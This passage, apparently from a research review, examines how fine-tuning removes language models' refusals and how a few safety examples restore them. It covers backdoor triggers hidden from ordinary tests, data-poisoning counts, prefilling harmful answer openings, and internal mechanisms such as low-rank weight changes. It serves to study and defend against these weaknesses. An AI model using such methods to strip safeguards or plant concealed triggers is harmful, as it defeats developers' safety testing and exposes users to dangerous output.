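Milder training on the same instructions did much less harm. With LoRA, the MMLU score of the model with 10,000 extra examples did not fall, and its attack success rate reached 11.0%. Qi and colleagues had trained Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca for a full epoch, with a lower learning rate and much larger batches, and fully harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Their far larger dataset therefore did less damage than 100 instructions did in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and judges, but Qi and colleagues also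 found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

Aggressive training is only part of the explanation, however. Full fine-tuning on 100 instructions removed most of Qwen's refusals, raising its attack success rates to between 63.6% and 72.4%, but lowered its scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by only three to five points.

There was also less to undo than the figure of 10,000 suggests. Most of those examples probably changed the model very little, since the model with 256 extra examples had already reached an attack success rate of 0%.

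The effects of harmful training look just as fragile when measured by the number of examples needed to reverse them. In the repair experiments, one safety example reversed the compliance that models had learned from 1,000 harmful examples. Both results suggest that recently learned behaviour is easy to displace, whether it is refusing or complying. The repair result does not show that a safety example is a thousand times as powerful as a harmful one.

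Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are more fragile than other things a model learns. For comparison, they trained models on science questions from a test called SciQ and then on 100 Alpaca instructions. Llama's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%, much smaller changes than those in the attack success rates. But Llama had scored 92.6% before any training on SciQ, so this mostly tested an ability it already had. A single result from Qwen supports their argument more directly. Training on news articles raised its score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4, and the Alpaca instructions lowered it to 37.9, so about four fifths of the gain remained.

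Results on two other safety tests are fairly consistent with the idea that the Alpaca instructions cancelled the extra safety training. On StrongReject, the 10,000 extra examples raised Llama's share of safe answers from 44.8% to 90.5%, and the 100 Alpaca instructions lowered it to 47.0%. On requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the safety score rose from 16.0 to 64.2 and then fell to 27.0. On both tests, the model lost most of the safety gained from the extra training but remained slightly safer than Meta's untouched release. On the main list of requests, it ended far less safe than that release, so it must also have lost some of the effect of Meta's own safety training there.

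### Safety examples and hidden triggers

A model can also keep its refusals in ordinary tests but lose them when a request contains a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with three "magic words" added to each request, and on 100 safety examples without those words. On ordinary test requests, 4.2% of the model's answers were fully harmful, not far above the original model's 1.8%. Adding the magic words to the same requests raised the rate to 63.3%.

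The safety examples helped to hide the damage. They taught the model to refuse when the magic words were absent, just as BackdoorAlign teaches a model to refuse when a secret prompt is present, so a company that tested only requests without the magic words would have seen an almost fully protected model. The safety examples also weakened the harmful behaviour somewhat, since 100 harmful examples alone had produced a rate of 91.8%.

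Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger in three models and then applied their usual repair. Its single safety example does not contain the trigger.

| Model | Original rate | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.4%, then 0.0% | 92.7%, then 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.5%, then 15.5% | 82.4%, then 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 58.2%, then 9.1% | 92.7%, then 10.6% |

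After the repair, even requests with the trigger succeeded less often than ordinary requests had on the original models. One safety example was enough to counter the trigger, while a hundred had failed to do so in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The difference is most likely due to timing. Qi and colleagues trained on the safety examples and the triggered harmful examples together, so the model could fit both by complying only when the trigger was present. The repair included no examples of compliance, so the training to refuse also affected requests with the trigger.

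Only the Llama result is a good test of a hidden trigger. Mistral and Qwen complied with about half of the ordinary requests before the repair, so much of their damage was visible without the trigger. The description of the training data also conflicts with the stated aim of a model that stays safe without the trigger, because it lists harmful answers both with and without it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports how many training examples it takes to weaken a trigger. In one experiment, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German whenever it saw a trigger, using 90 or 180 triggered examples in a set of 10,000. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, then trained the model to answer German questions in English.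 Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples greatly weakened the trigger. After 100, it still worked, but less than 30% of the time. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 corrective examples brought the trigger's success rate close to zero.

Weakening GPT-3.5 Turbo's trigger therefore took roughly as many examples as planting it had, or somewhat fewer. The two counts are closer than in the one-example repair, but this test involved a switch of language, which may be easier or harder to reverse than harmful compliance. The researchers also trained on one example at a time, so 100 examples meant 100 gradient steps, compared with ten steps in the one-example repair.

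Timing also mattered for the harmful-compliance trigger that the same researchers planted in Llama 3.1 8B. Mixing harmless data with the triggered examples hardly weakened the trigger, but training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced its success to nearly zero. Ordinary data thus weakened a habit of complying, as it had weakened refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

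The researchers planted the language trigger in Pythia with three different mixtures of triggered and clean data. In all three cases, the trigger worked almost every time at first, but further clean training weakened it at different speeds. Its high initial success rate was therefore a poor predictor of how long it would last, just as the 0% attack success rate was a poor predictor of how long Llama's refusals would last.

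Larger models may keep a trigger for longer. In a 2024 experiment cited by the poisoning researchers, Hubinger and colleagues planted triggers in Claude models. The triggers survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also large, but the poisoning researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes relatively few weights, which could make a trigger planted that way easier to remove.

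### Several rounds of damage and repair

There is little evidence about what happens when a repaired model is damaged again. The main source is *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than the one behind the one-example repair. The study put Llama 3.1 8B through five rounds of damage and repair. Each round trained the model on 390 harmful examples and then on 950 safety examples. Both stages used ORPO, which trains a model to imitate a preferred answer while making a rejected one less likely. Three other models voted on whether the Llama model's answers to 1,900 harmful requests were safe.

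Both kinds of training became less effective from round to round. Training to remove refusals led to fewer unsafe answers than in earlier rounds, and training to restore refusals left more of these answers. A developer therefore could not count on a repair that worked once to work equally well every time. General ability declined modestly. The researchers expect the rates of unsafe answers to settle eventually.

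One variant used the same 390 questions, pairs of answers and training method for both removal and repair, and swapped only which answer the model should prefer. This makes the comparison unusually fair. Repair worked better than with either of the other two safety datasets tested, but it did not exactly undo the removal. Over repeated rounds, the rate of unsafe answers after removal fell and the rate after repair rose, until both settled.

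A likely reason is that each stage adds new changes to the weights without removing the earlier ones. A model that has been damaged and repaired may therefore give safe answers but still differ from the original in ways that affect the next round.

Repair was much less effective with 500 examples from a preference dataset released by Anthropic. The first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds, the share settled at about 77%, and neither kind of training changed it much. A single refusal had worked far better in the other group's repair. In such preference data, the better answer only has to be less harmful than the worse one, so it is often not a refusal. The test was also stricter, since the undamaged Llama model already gave unsafe answers to 35% of the test requests.

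Some models have more durable refusals to begin with. When Zhang, Li and colleagues used LoRA to train models on their harmful examples, the share of unsafe answers rose from 35% to 74% for Llama but only from 2% to 9% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. But full fine-tuning raised Gemma's share to 51%, and ORPO raised it to 80%.

They also gave safety training to Gemma models that had resisted the damage, and three of the six training methods made these models less safe. This fits the disappointing results Guo and colleagues got from the 256 extra examples. More safety data can evidently weaken refusals that already worked, at least when the data is narrower than the developer's own.

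The five-round experiment used hundreds of safety examples per repair, on one model and with one training method, so it doesn't show how long a repair with one or ten examples would last. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues trained their repaired models further. Guo and colleagues could have repeated their test by training the repaired models on another 100 Alpaca instructions. If those models lost their refusals faster than the originals had, that would show that ten safety examples had restored the models' behaviour on the test but not their resistance to further training.

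### Repaired models and jailbreak prompts

Users can also try to get around restored refusals without any training, by rewording their requests as jailbreak prompts. Neither of the two main repair studies tested this. Zhang, Li and colleagues excluded jailbreak prompts as a separate problem, since a damaged model answers harmful requests without them. That justifies leaving them out when measuring damage but not when measuring repair, because a repaired model is supposed to resist them again.

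The closest thing to such a test is an example printed by Zhang and colleagues, in which their repaired Llama model refuses a request about explosives despite a standing instruction to always carry out users' instructions. That instruction is mild pressure compared with a real jailbreak prompt, which may invent a role for the model or dictate how its answer should begin.

A repaired model may be weaker against such prompts. Guo and colleagues describe refusal as partly a shallow mechanism near the model's output, which would make it easy both to break and to restore. If a quick repair mainly changes how answers begin, a prompt that forces a different beginning might get past it. The original model could have the same weakness, so a useful test would give the same jailbreak prompts to the original and repaired models.

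## Measurements inside the network

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals in a few gradient steps, and a repair can restore them about as quickly. Researchers have looked for a single cause of both by comparing the opening words of answers, the directions in which training moves the weights, and the layers where a refusal becomes more or less likely than a compliant answer.

### The first words of an answer

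A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "I cannot" rarely goes on to explain how to commit a crime. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers to harmful requests and leaves the rest of each answer much as it was. Some of them had also worked on the ten-example attack.

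They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every token of the answer, they compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base model gave to the next token. If x is the request and y with subscript <k is the part of the answer before token k, the difference at that point is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

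which is zero where the two models agree. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of the harmful answers themselves, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers climbed from near zero to over 50%.

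The refusals nearly always begin with the same few words. Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues then forced the base models, which had no safety training, to start their answers with the same words.

| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
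|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In repair experiments by Guo and colleagues, damaged models complied less often after the opening "I'm sorry". Base models also comply less often after this opening, although they have no safety training to recover. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the damaged models recovered their safety training.

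Harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer most. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, those tokens had the largest loss and gradients, and their probabilities shifted most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which covers requests for harmful code, reports a similar change in five models. The probability that an answer would open with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 before harmful fine-tuning to 0.03–0.07 after it.

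These probabilities may explain why repair is also quick. In one of the five models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.86 to 0.05. Training on a token pushes its score up with a strength of one minus the token's current probability. A compliant opening had a probability of at most 0.14 in the original model, so a harmful example pushed it with a strength of at least 0.86. A safety example would push a refusal opening in the damaged model with a strength of at least 0.95, because its probability there was at most 0.05. By this rough calculation, the push at the first word is about as strong for repair as for removal.

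Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the shallowness of refusals to how models are usually trained. People who write example refusals don't start them with part of a harmful answer. During RLHF, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. Researchers have since trained models to refuse later in a reply too, so this weakness is not inevitable.

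### Few directions in the weights

Training may also be quick because it has to change the weights in only a few ways. The gradient gives the change to each weight that would lower the loss fastest. Since a layer's weights are arranged in large matrices, the gradient for each one is a matrix of the same size. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, or directions, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give their strengths, largest first. The share of the total "energy" in the k strongest directions is

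$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for the gradient of a refusal. The 20 strongest directions, out of thousands possible, held 86% of the energy in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen2.5.

They also tested whether those directions are enough to repair the damaged models. Instead of training the models again, they changed the weights along only the strongest directions of the safety gradient, and using 20 directions restored safety to about its original level. In a Llama 2-Chat model damaged by training on database queries mixed with harmful examples, too small a change left many harmful answers, while one only slightly too large made the model refuse harmless requests.

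Part of this concentration would appear with any short example, because a weight matrix's gradient on a single example cannot have more non-zero singular values than the example has tokens. Zhang and colleagues give no comparison figures for harmful or ordinary examples. Guo and colleagues provide a rough comparison using a related measure of sensitivity, described below. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions, and they estimated that 8 directions mattered for refusals and 11 for science questions. Refusal is more concentrated by this measure, but answering science questions also depends on few directions.

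Zhang and colleagues next asked whether one example pulls the weights in the same directions as the whole safety set. If the columns of U are the directions for the single example and those of Ū the directions for the average over the set, their overlap is

$$\phi=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}\bar U\rVert_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank}U,\ \operatorname{rank}\bar U)}.$$

The numerator sums the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. The result is 0 when the sets are orthogonal and 1 when the smaller lies entirely within the larger. For the three general requests that had worked best as repairs, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94 across four models.

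The measure is not decisive without a baseline. A larger set of directions fills more of the available space, so it overlaps more with any example, even an unrelated one. If the whole set's gradient used every available direction, every example would score 1. The score for the malware example would also be useful, because repair with that example left a much higher attack success rate than repair with the three general ones. If the malware example overlapped just as much, the overlap could not explain why some examples repair a model better than others.

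Zhang and colleagues also say that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. This would explain how one refusal can cancel a hundred harmful answers, but they report no measurement of it. The overlap score can't show whether gradients are opposite, because squaring removes the sign and two exactly opposite gradients would score 1. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients would test the claim, with −1 meaning opposite and 0 meaning unrelated. The gradients are probably somewhat opposed at the first word, where raising the probability of a refusal must lower the probability of everything else. This reason doesn't apply to the later words of a long harmful answer and a short refusal.

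*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that harmful training itself makes a concentrated change. The researchers trained six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5 to 100 harmful examples. Five examples, half as many as in the ten-example attack, were enough to remove nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, while OLMo 2 7B did not lose most of its refusals until the set reached 25. The researchers then subtracted the original weights from the damaged ones to isolate the change made by training, and deleted the two strongest directions of that change in each matrix.

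On four models, this restored refusals on 76% to 100% of harmful requests, while deleting two random directions restored them on at most 26%. The method needed a copy of the original weights but no safety examples. It also avoided the over-refusal that can follow a repair by training. Averaged over 12 runs, the repaired models refused 0.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 3.5% for the originals.

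Longer training spread the damage across more directions. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples for eight epochs instead of three, deleting the two strongest directions restored only 35% of the original refusals, down from 99%. The number of directions therefore depends on the training as well as on how the model represents refusals.

### Curvature and the final layers

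Guo and colleagues looked for the part of the network where harmless fine-tuning disrupts refusals. They started with curvature, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights alters a model's answers. For a small change Δθ, the shift in the model's probabilities is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sensitive direction. If this value is high, a small step in that direction is enough to change the model's behaviour.

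The researchers estimated the curvature for refusals from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. Safety training had lowered it about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca instructions lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices. In the comparison model, trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the curvature for science answers only about 1.2-fold in that matrix.

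They conclude that refusals depend on a sensitive path near the output, which even harmless training can disturb. However, the 11-fold rise may partly be a result of the damage to refusals. The estimate squares the gradient of each refusal, and that gradient grows when the model assigns refusals a low probability. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to have a higher value even without any other change, and gradients only 3.3 times as large would produce the 11-fold rise. This doesn't explain why the increase was confined to the last layers, so the location of the increase is more informative than its size.

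Which came first matters little for repair, because a larger gradient for refusals means a safety example will move these weights further than it would have before the damage.

Guo and colleagues then examined the model's internal states as it computes the first word of an answer. They used the logit lens, which converts the state after any layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. At each layer, they subtracted the highest score among a list of compliant words from the highest score among a list of refusal words. A positive margin means that the top refusal word scores higher than the top compliant word.

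In the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, the score for refusal overtook the score for compliance in the late layers. After training on the 100 Alpaca instructions, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. The model still produced a signal to refuse, but its signal to comply was stronger.

To test cause and effect, they used activation patching. They ran the aligned and damaged models on the same request, copied the aligned model's state at one layer into the damaged model, and let the damaged model continue. If m is the margin, the share restored by copying layer ℓ is

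$$\frac{m^{(\ell)}-m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{aligned}}-m_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

Copying the last layer's state from the aligned model into the model that had lost its refusals restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin, and copying in the other direction turned the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the last layer is the main cause of the lost refusals.

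The 96.9% of the margin restored by copying the last layer's state can't show where the damage was. After that layer, the model only rescales the state and converts it into token scores. If the two models did this identically, copying the state would restore 100% of the margin wherever the damage was. Lee and colleagues therefore used the last layer's result as a ceiling for judging the earlier layers.

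In their own patching experiments, they found an earlier turning point in models trained on 100 harmful examples. They replaced the state for the whole request and every word of the answer, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored refusals on at most 5% of requests at layer 12 of 32, and on 77% to 91% at layer 15. The later layers still had their damaged weights, but the model could refuse when it received a good state from halfway through the network. In the other five models, the turning point came between about half and four fifths of the way through.

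The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Guo and colleagues trained on harmless data and patched only the position of the first word. But another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the damage can occur in different layers. They repeated the harmful fine-tuning with the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers frozen, so that training could not change them. The model still lost nearly all its refusals, and the turning point moved up to layer 27 or 28. Freezing those layers did preserve the refusals when there were only five harmful examples, so a provider might use this method to protect against a few harmful examples that get into the training data by accident.

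### Conflicting examples or general drift

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. One explanation is that, for some harmless examples, a training step that lowers the loss on them raises the loss on refusals. If so, leaving out the worst of these examples should protect the model. Guo and colleagues argue instead that the general drift of the weights during fine-tuning is enough to disrupt a sensitive mechanism, whichever harmless examples a developer uses.

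The table compares attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B after training on 100 random Alpaca instructions and on two sets of 100 low-conflict ones, each picked by a different ranking method.

| Extra safety examples beforehand | 100 random | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.5% | 70.6% |

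Avoiding conflict helped in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 percentage points, but more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded in all six. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is and that drift can cause damage without conflict. The results support only the first conclusion, because the lowest-ranked examples have the least conflict available in Alpaca, which may still be a lot. Ham and colleagues often found conflict with the alignment data even when the customer's data was harmless.

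The first method also ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful examples. This ranking is a good measure of conflict with refusals only if harmful and safety gradients point in opposite directions, and none of these studies measured whether they do.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) gives the conflict explanation more direct support. The researchers trained a model on different versions of 100 harmless Alpaca requests, always with the same harmless answers. The versions differed in how often the model refused them before training.

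| Requests the model refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The more often the training contradicted a refusal, the more harmful the model became on other requests. With the original wording, training on a hundred ordinary instructions left the score practically unchanged, at 1.00 compared with 1.01 before, though the same number removed most refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Whether fine-tuning on harmless data does that much damage evidently depends on the model or the training settings.

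Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe a mechanism that would combine the two explanations. In their theory, harmless training may at first move the weights almost at right angles to the directions on which safety depends, leaving no conflict to detect. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can gradually turn the updates toward those directions. A method that ranks examples only once, before training begins, would miss this.

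Part of the theory was tested on two small models, of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The total change in the weights was used to calculate how far training had moved each model along its safety-sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this score was higher for most of the datasets that made the models harmful than for the ordinary ones. The result was not clear for LoRA, or for a set of Alpaca instructions chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. Because the score uses only the change at the end of training, it can't show whether the weights moved towards the safety directions from the beginning or turned towards them later. Recording the angle between the task and safety gradients at every step would distinguish these two cases.

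### What fine-tuning leaves intact

The drift and conflict explanations both assume that something worth restoring survives harmful fine-tuning. That may be the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by training a probe on the original models' internal states and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one was still between 0.89 and nearly 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Across all six models, the range was 0.75 to nearly 1.

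Fine-tuning did more damage to the probe's cutoff. It shifted the scores of all requests together, so the old cutoff often put nearly all of them on the same side. Moving the cutoff, using only harmless requests as a guide, recovered much of the lost accuracy. A shift of this kind would be easy to make and reverse, but Lee and colleagues did not show that moving the cutoff restores refusals.

Models learn most of this knowledge of harm before safety training. New probes trained on base models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the safety-trained versions of the same models. A one-example repair may therefore rely largely on distinctions the model learned from ordinary text. Safety training would then have added the link from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen that link with a small change.

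Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, claim more broadly that harmless fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. They measured the loss on individual harmful texts before and after fine-tuning three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.85 to 0.995, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other data. But a high correlation shows only that the texts a model was least likely to produce before training are still the ones it is least likely to produce. If training lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, even though the model had become more likely to produce all of them and therefore less safe.

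The link to refusal does seem to change. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) identified a small group of directions in Llama 3.1 8B's internal states that lead to refusals, then trained the model on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated those directions less and less. The researchers also identified the refusal directions again in the damaged model and found that they had moved, and that they kept moving as training continued. *RefusalGuard* concludes that fine-tuning displaces the refusal mechanism rather than just leaving it unused.

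Deleting two directions from the weights showed that a displaced mechanism may still be easy to restore. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one. But restoring one direction is not always enough. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal direction back to the internal states of a damaged Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered few refusals, although copying the full state had worked.

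Emergent misalignment suggests that not every such mechanism works as a simple switch. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5 14B that existed before the training that made the model misaligned. Blocking them throughout that training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced a rate of up to 45.4%. But three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights after training failed, and in one of them the structure re-formed inside the directions that had been cleared. A model can therefore behave well on a test again while keeping the tendency that caused the bad behaviour.

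For refusals, the measurements support a more limited version of the switch. Models still largely recognize harm after fine-tuning, and a small change to the weights can determine whether that recognition leads to a refusal. That would explain why removing and restoring refusals both take few examples. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tracked the same internal measurement through both removal and repair by training, so they did not establish that safety examples reverse the change that removed the refusals. Most of the internal measurements also come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model measured has 14 billion. The repair of GPT-4.1 shows that lost refusals can return just as easily in a commercial model, but outside researchers cannot examine its internals to check whether they return in the same way.

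## Theoretical arguments about a built-in asymmetry

Several theories predict that refusals are inherently fragile, no matter how a developer teaches them. According to the best known, a model learns language from trillions of words and refusals from far fewer, so further training should pull it back toward what it learned first. By contrast, if a small change to the weights can switch refusals off and on again, removing and restoring them should be about equally easy.

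### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model elastic if a simple procedure can return it nearly to its state before alignment, using far less data than the alignment training did. They expect two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more thoroughly it was aligned.

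The theory treats training as compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/100 takes nearly 7. The average code length is the training loss in different units, so training a model on several datasets is equivalent to finding one code that compresses them all well. A model of limited size can't compress every dataset as well as possible, and favouring the largest one reduces the total code length more.

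In the mathematics, this compromise is a weighted average. If dataset i has size |Dᵢ| and gives some answer the probability pᵢ, the model fitted to three datasets gives it

$$p=\frac{|D_1|\,p_1+|D_2|\,p_2+|D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1|+|D_2|+|D_3|}.$$

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small further dataset that disturbs the model. Let k be |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l be |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, the theorem states that

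$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where Θ means "of the same order as". Ji and colleagues take this to mean that a disturbance worsens the fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

Suppose a developer uses 15 trillion tokens for pretraining and 150 million for alignment. Then

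$$k=\frac{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{150{,}000{,}000}=100{,}000,$$

and the alignment data should lose out about 100,000 times as fast. But the theorem gives only a ratio. In the proof, γ₂ changes at a rate of about 1/k and γ₁ at about 1/k², leaving constants aside. A disturbance of 1.5 million tokens (l = 0.01) would therefore change γ₂ by about 0.0000001. That is vastly more than the change in γ₁ and still next to nothing, so the theorem does not predict that ten examples could remove a model's refusals.

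The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define γ as a constant minus the code length, so a rising γ means a shorter code and a better fit, yet they interpret the rise as a worsening. By their definition, the disturbance slightly improves the fit to the alignment data. This can happen because the proof assumes that the disturbing data is statistically independent of the other two datasets. The average consists almost entirely of pretraining data, which fits the alignment data poorly, and adding unrelated data makes it slightly less lopsided. But harmful examples directly contradict refusals, which violates the independence assumption, so the theorem does not cover the ten-example attack.

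### Experiments on resistance and rebound

The experiments support elasticity better than the proof does. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models for one epoch on each of three datasets, saving a version after each third of the data. They then trained the versions on one another's answers to new prompts. The table shows the training loss for training the third version on the first version's answers (back) and the first on the third's (forward).

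| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: back, forward | Llama 2 13B: back, forward | Llama 3 8B: back, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.167, 0.235 | 0.184, 0.235 | 0.234, 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.201, 0.254 | 0.183, 0.243 | 0.239, 0.290 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.285, 0.288 | 0.246, 0.261 | 0.228, 0.271 |

Going back to the earlier version gave the lower loss here and in all 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions. But loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if the earlier versions gave more predictable answers, going back would look easier even without any pull toward pretraining. Some of the differences on the safety data were also very small, the smallest being 0.0007.

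To test rebound, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline levelled off after the initial drop, and Ji and colleagues attribute this to the models having nearly reached their pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive and then negative film reviews. The initial drop became steeper as the size of Qwen models increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and as TinyLlama's pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

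More safety training can make refusals more durable. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, models trained on 10,000 extra safety examples nearly always kept more of their refusals than models trained on 256. Those models had already been through a developer's safety training, while Ji and colleagues started from base models, so both results can be right. But Guo and colleagues' results still rule out a general law that more deeply aligned models rebound further.

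Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution, an assumption they did not verify. They also say they could not afford to test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, and they leave open how much data it takes for elasticity to appear.

### Elasticity and the repair results

One safety example was enough to restore a model's refusals, although elasticity seems to predict that restoring them should be hard. A model that has lost its refusals should be closer to its pretrained state, so restoring them would mean moving it away from that state again, against its tendency to return.

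The theorem describes the best fit to all the data at once, whereas a developer trains a model on one dataset after another. With k at 100,000, the alignment data would make up a hundred-thousandth of the average, and the jointly fitted model would refuse almost nothing that the pretraining data answers. Actual models refuse partly because their safety training came last. Whoever trains the model next gets the same advantage, whether they use harmful examples or safety examples.

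The order of training data can matter within pretraining too. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models trained on a steady mixture of aligned and misaligned text with models trained on a mixture whose misaligned share rose over time. The two groups were about equally likely to produce misaligned text at the end of pretraining. After the same fine-tuning on aligned text, the models trained on the rising share were much less likely to produce misaligned text when prompts probed for it directly. A theory based only on dataset sizes cannot explain that difference.

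Compression is also an indirect measure of refusals. It averages over every token of the alignment data, while a refusal depends mostly on the first few words of an answer. A model can stop refusing with little change in that average, or still refuse after the average has become much worse.

There is some evidence that models become less safe as they move back toward their pretrained versions. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from the same dataset. Examples with the largest gradients moved the models closest to their pretrained versions and damaged safety the most. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with these examples, and to 5.8% with examples that had medium-sized gradients. But the direction of each gradient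 correlated only modestly (0.18 to 0.41) with the direction back to the pretrained weights, and only in the final layers. The high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style, so a change of format may account for much of the movement.

One defence of elasticity is that harmful fine-tuning pushes a model beyond its pretrained state. In separate tests, damaged versions of Llama 2-Chat complied with harmful requests more often than the base model did. If so, a pull toward the pretrained state would help repair at first but could not complete it, because repaired models refuse far more than base models do. Ji and colleagues did find rebound in the opposite direction when they trained models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second. That suggests a general tendency for recent training to be reversed, which would favour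 repair as much as removal.

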